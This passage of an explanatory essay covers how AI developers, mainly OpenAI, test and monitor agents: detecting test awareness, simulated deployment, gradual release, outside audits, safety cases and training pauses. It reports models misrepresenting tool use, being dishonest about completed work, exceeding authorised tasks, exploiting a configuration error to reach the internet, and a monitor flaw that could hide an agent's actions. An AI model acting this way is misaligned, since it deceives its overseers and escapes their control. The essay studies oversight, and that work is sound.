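| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 62% to 76% |

Tests of ability were just as easy to recognise. On a private set of questions called OpenAI-Proof QA, the detector classified only 1.1% of attempts as real use, compared with about 94.6% of real conversations, so $w$ is about 85 before we consider any other difference. On SWE-bench, it classified every attempt as a test, so $w$ has no bound.

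But this is the worst case, because the detector was asked to look for tests and mostly relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. A model doing ordinary work may never consider whether it is being tested, or may consider it and behave the same way. Bad behaviour in a recognisable test is also still informative, since the model misbehaved even when it expected someone to be watching, though good behaviour in such a test is harder to interpret.

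### Tests built from real conversations

One remedy is to take the tests from real use, as OpenAI does with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow it to use their data, removes identifying details, and deletes the old model's last reply from each. The new model writes its own reply, and a grader checks it for about 20 kinds of bad behaviour. If one kind appears in 10 of 100,000 replies, OpenAI predicts the same rate after release. It then measures the real rate to check the prediction.

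The detector classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. By this measure $w$ is about 1, a large improvement on 85.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested simulated deployment on 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Its predictions had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in 13 cases where the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half after a release. Simulated deployment correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the prompts.

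The simulation did less well against a simple baseline, which assumed that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate for 11 of 20 behaviours but no better on average, because many of the rates had hardly changed. Of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed substantially, which matter most to a decision about release, the simulation was more accurate for 8.

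The simulation's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can work to reduce. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

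Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and websites that keep changing. The researchers replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, with another model simulating the tools' responses. Once they gave that model the old code and records of past tool responses, a judge could barely tell the simulated sessions from the real ones.

Like any other test, the method has difficulty with rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. With 10 million messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would appear 50 times daily. The simulated replies also start from conversations that people had with an older model. If the old model stopped after an hour and the new one can work alone for three days, the records contain no examples of the conditions the new model would face on the third day.

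Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams, Sheahan and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That is surprisingly good for such old data, but the test covered only chat, and no similar public collection has been shown to work for agents.

### Releasing a little at a time

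Another response is to accept that tests will miss some failures and release the agent gradually. Suppose an agent fails three times in 100,000 episodes, and the company starts by giving it 1% of its 10 million daily episodes. The agent will fail about six times in the first two days. If monitoring catches half of all failures, the company has a 95% chance of seeing at least one by then. A full release would have led to about 600 failures over the same two days.

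A small initial release works for failures that are moderately rare, appear quickly and can be undone. At 100,000 episodes a day, a failure that happens once in 10 million episodes would appear about once every 100 days. A small release can also do serious harm if a single failure is bad enough.

OpenAI followed this approach with the long-running model that posted its contest entry in public, and withdrew staff access when the unexpected behaviour appeared. It then turned the incidents into new tests and replayed some of the situations with a monitor that could pause a session. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. The company restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. Those weeks are encouraging, but the replays covered situations OpenAI already knew about,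 so they are weak evidence of how the monitor would handle new ones.

By November, OpenAI was monitoring its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal use with tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release to customers. It now cuts these models off from the live internet during training. That seems a sensible precaution after the summer's incidents, but it widens the gap between training and use, because customers will want agents that use the live internet and the agents will have had no practice on it. More of the evidence about how agents behave online therefore has to come from the slower stages after training.

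Outside evaluators can check whether a company's monitoring is as good as the company thinks. In a pilot study earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. The review found problems that OpenAI had missed, but outsiders depend on a company's cooperation both to do such a review and to check what happens afterwards.

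### A release that tests stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Internal tests had found that the model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done, and that, without asking users, it went beyond the tasks they had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

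The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the work was done. Jain said it was hard to balance making an agent push through obstacles with keeping it within its permissions. Training that rewards finished work could easily produce both changes, but OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

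Deployment evaluation worked well in this case. With the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI had let good scores from users outweigh its testers' doubts. Here, the tests measured behaviour that the company cared about, and it based its decision on the results. But the failures must have been fairly common for internal tests to find them, so the case is little evidence of whether the same tests would catch a rare one.

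OpenAI hopes to run more RL on the pulled model's base model and use it for later versions of GPT-6, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If it keeps retraining until a version passes the same tests, it could select for a model that does well on those tests specifically. Using new tests, or checking predictions against real use, would reduce that risk.

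### Safety cases before training continues

All of this evidence concerns the decision to release a model, but the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Developers therefore have to deal with some risks before or during training.

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It would like these documents to become *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or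 nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complications.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for what agents learn, how the company contains them and how it monitors them. Developers would clean up training tasks and adjust graders to penalise cheating. They would track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and block a run if recognition passes a set threshold. Automatic graders would not see a model's written reasoning, because training could otherwise teach the model to leave its intentions out of that reasoning. Developers would also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did.

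Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, any of several senior managers could veto a training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. A run would also pause automatically if nobody responded to a serious alert within a set time. This addresses a real weakness, because OpenAI's staff had seen some of the warning signs in May and July without understanding them.

The guidelines apply only to RL training, and leave out internal use and release to customers. A safety case also can't be stronger than the evidence in it. A developer who writes that an agent won't attack outside systems still has to support the claim with a finite number of tests, some of which the agent may recognise. But writing a safety case requires the developer to state its assumptions, so a reviewer can ask, for example, how $w$ was estimated and which situations nobody tested. Mowshowitz wasn't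 sure the proposal would be enough, but thought that if companies carried it out fully, it would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it stood.

OpenAI had already stopped training twice by then. In August, it paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, extend its monitoring and gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. It paused training again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

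OpenAI ended that second pause on 1 October, resuming RL training and internal use of its frontier models after 11 days, but didn't announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and several ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI then closed. OpenAI reported finding no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their actions from its monitors.

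Those tests check the container. They can justify restarting a run, but they don't show whether the agents inside would behave well outside it. They are also limited in the same way as any other test, because a team of today's agents can't show what a more capable team would find.

OpenAI has since proposed extending the principle to the whole industry. InfoCom, a Greek news site, reported on 1 December that the company wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed level of capability. For the first level, they would mainly have to show that they can still monitor the model. OpenAI would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the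 values OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.
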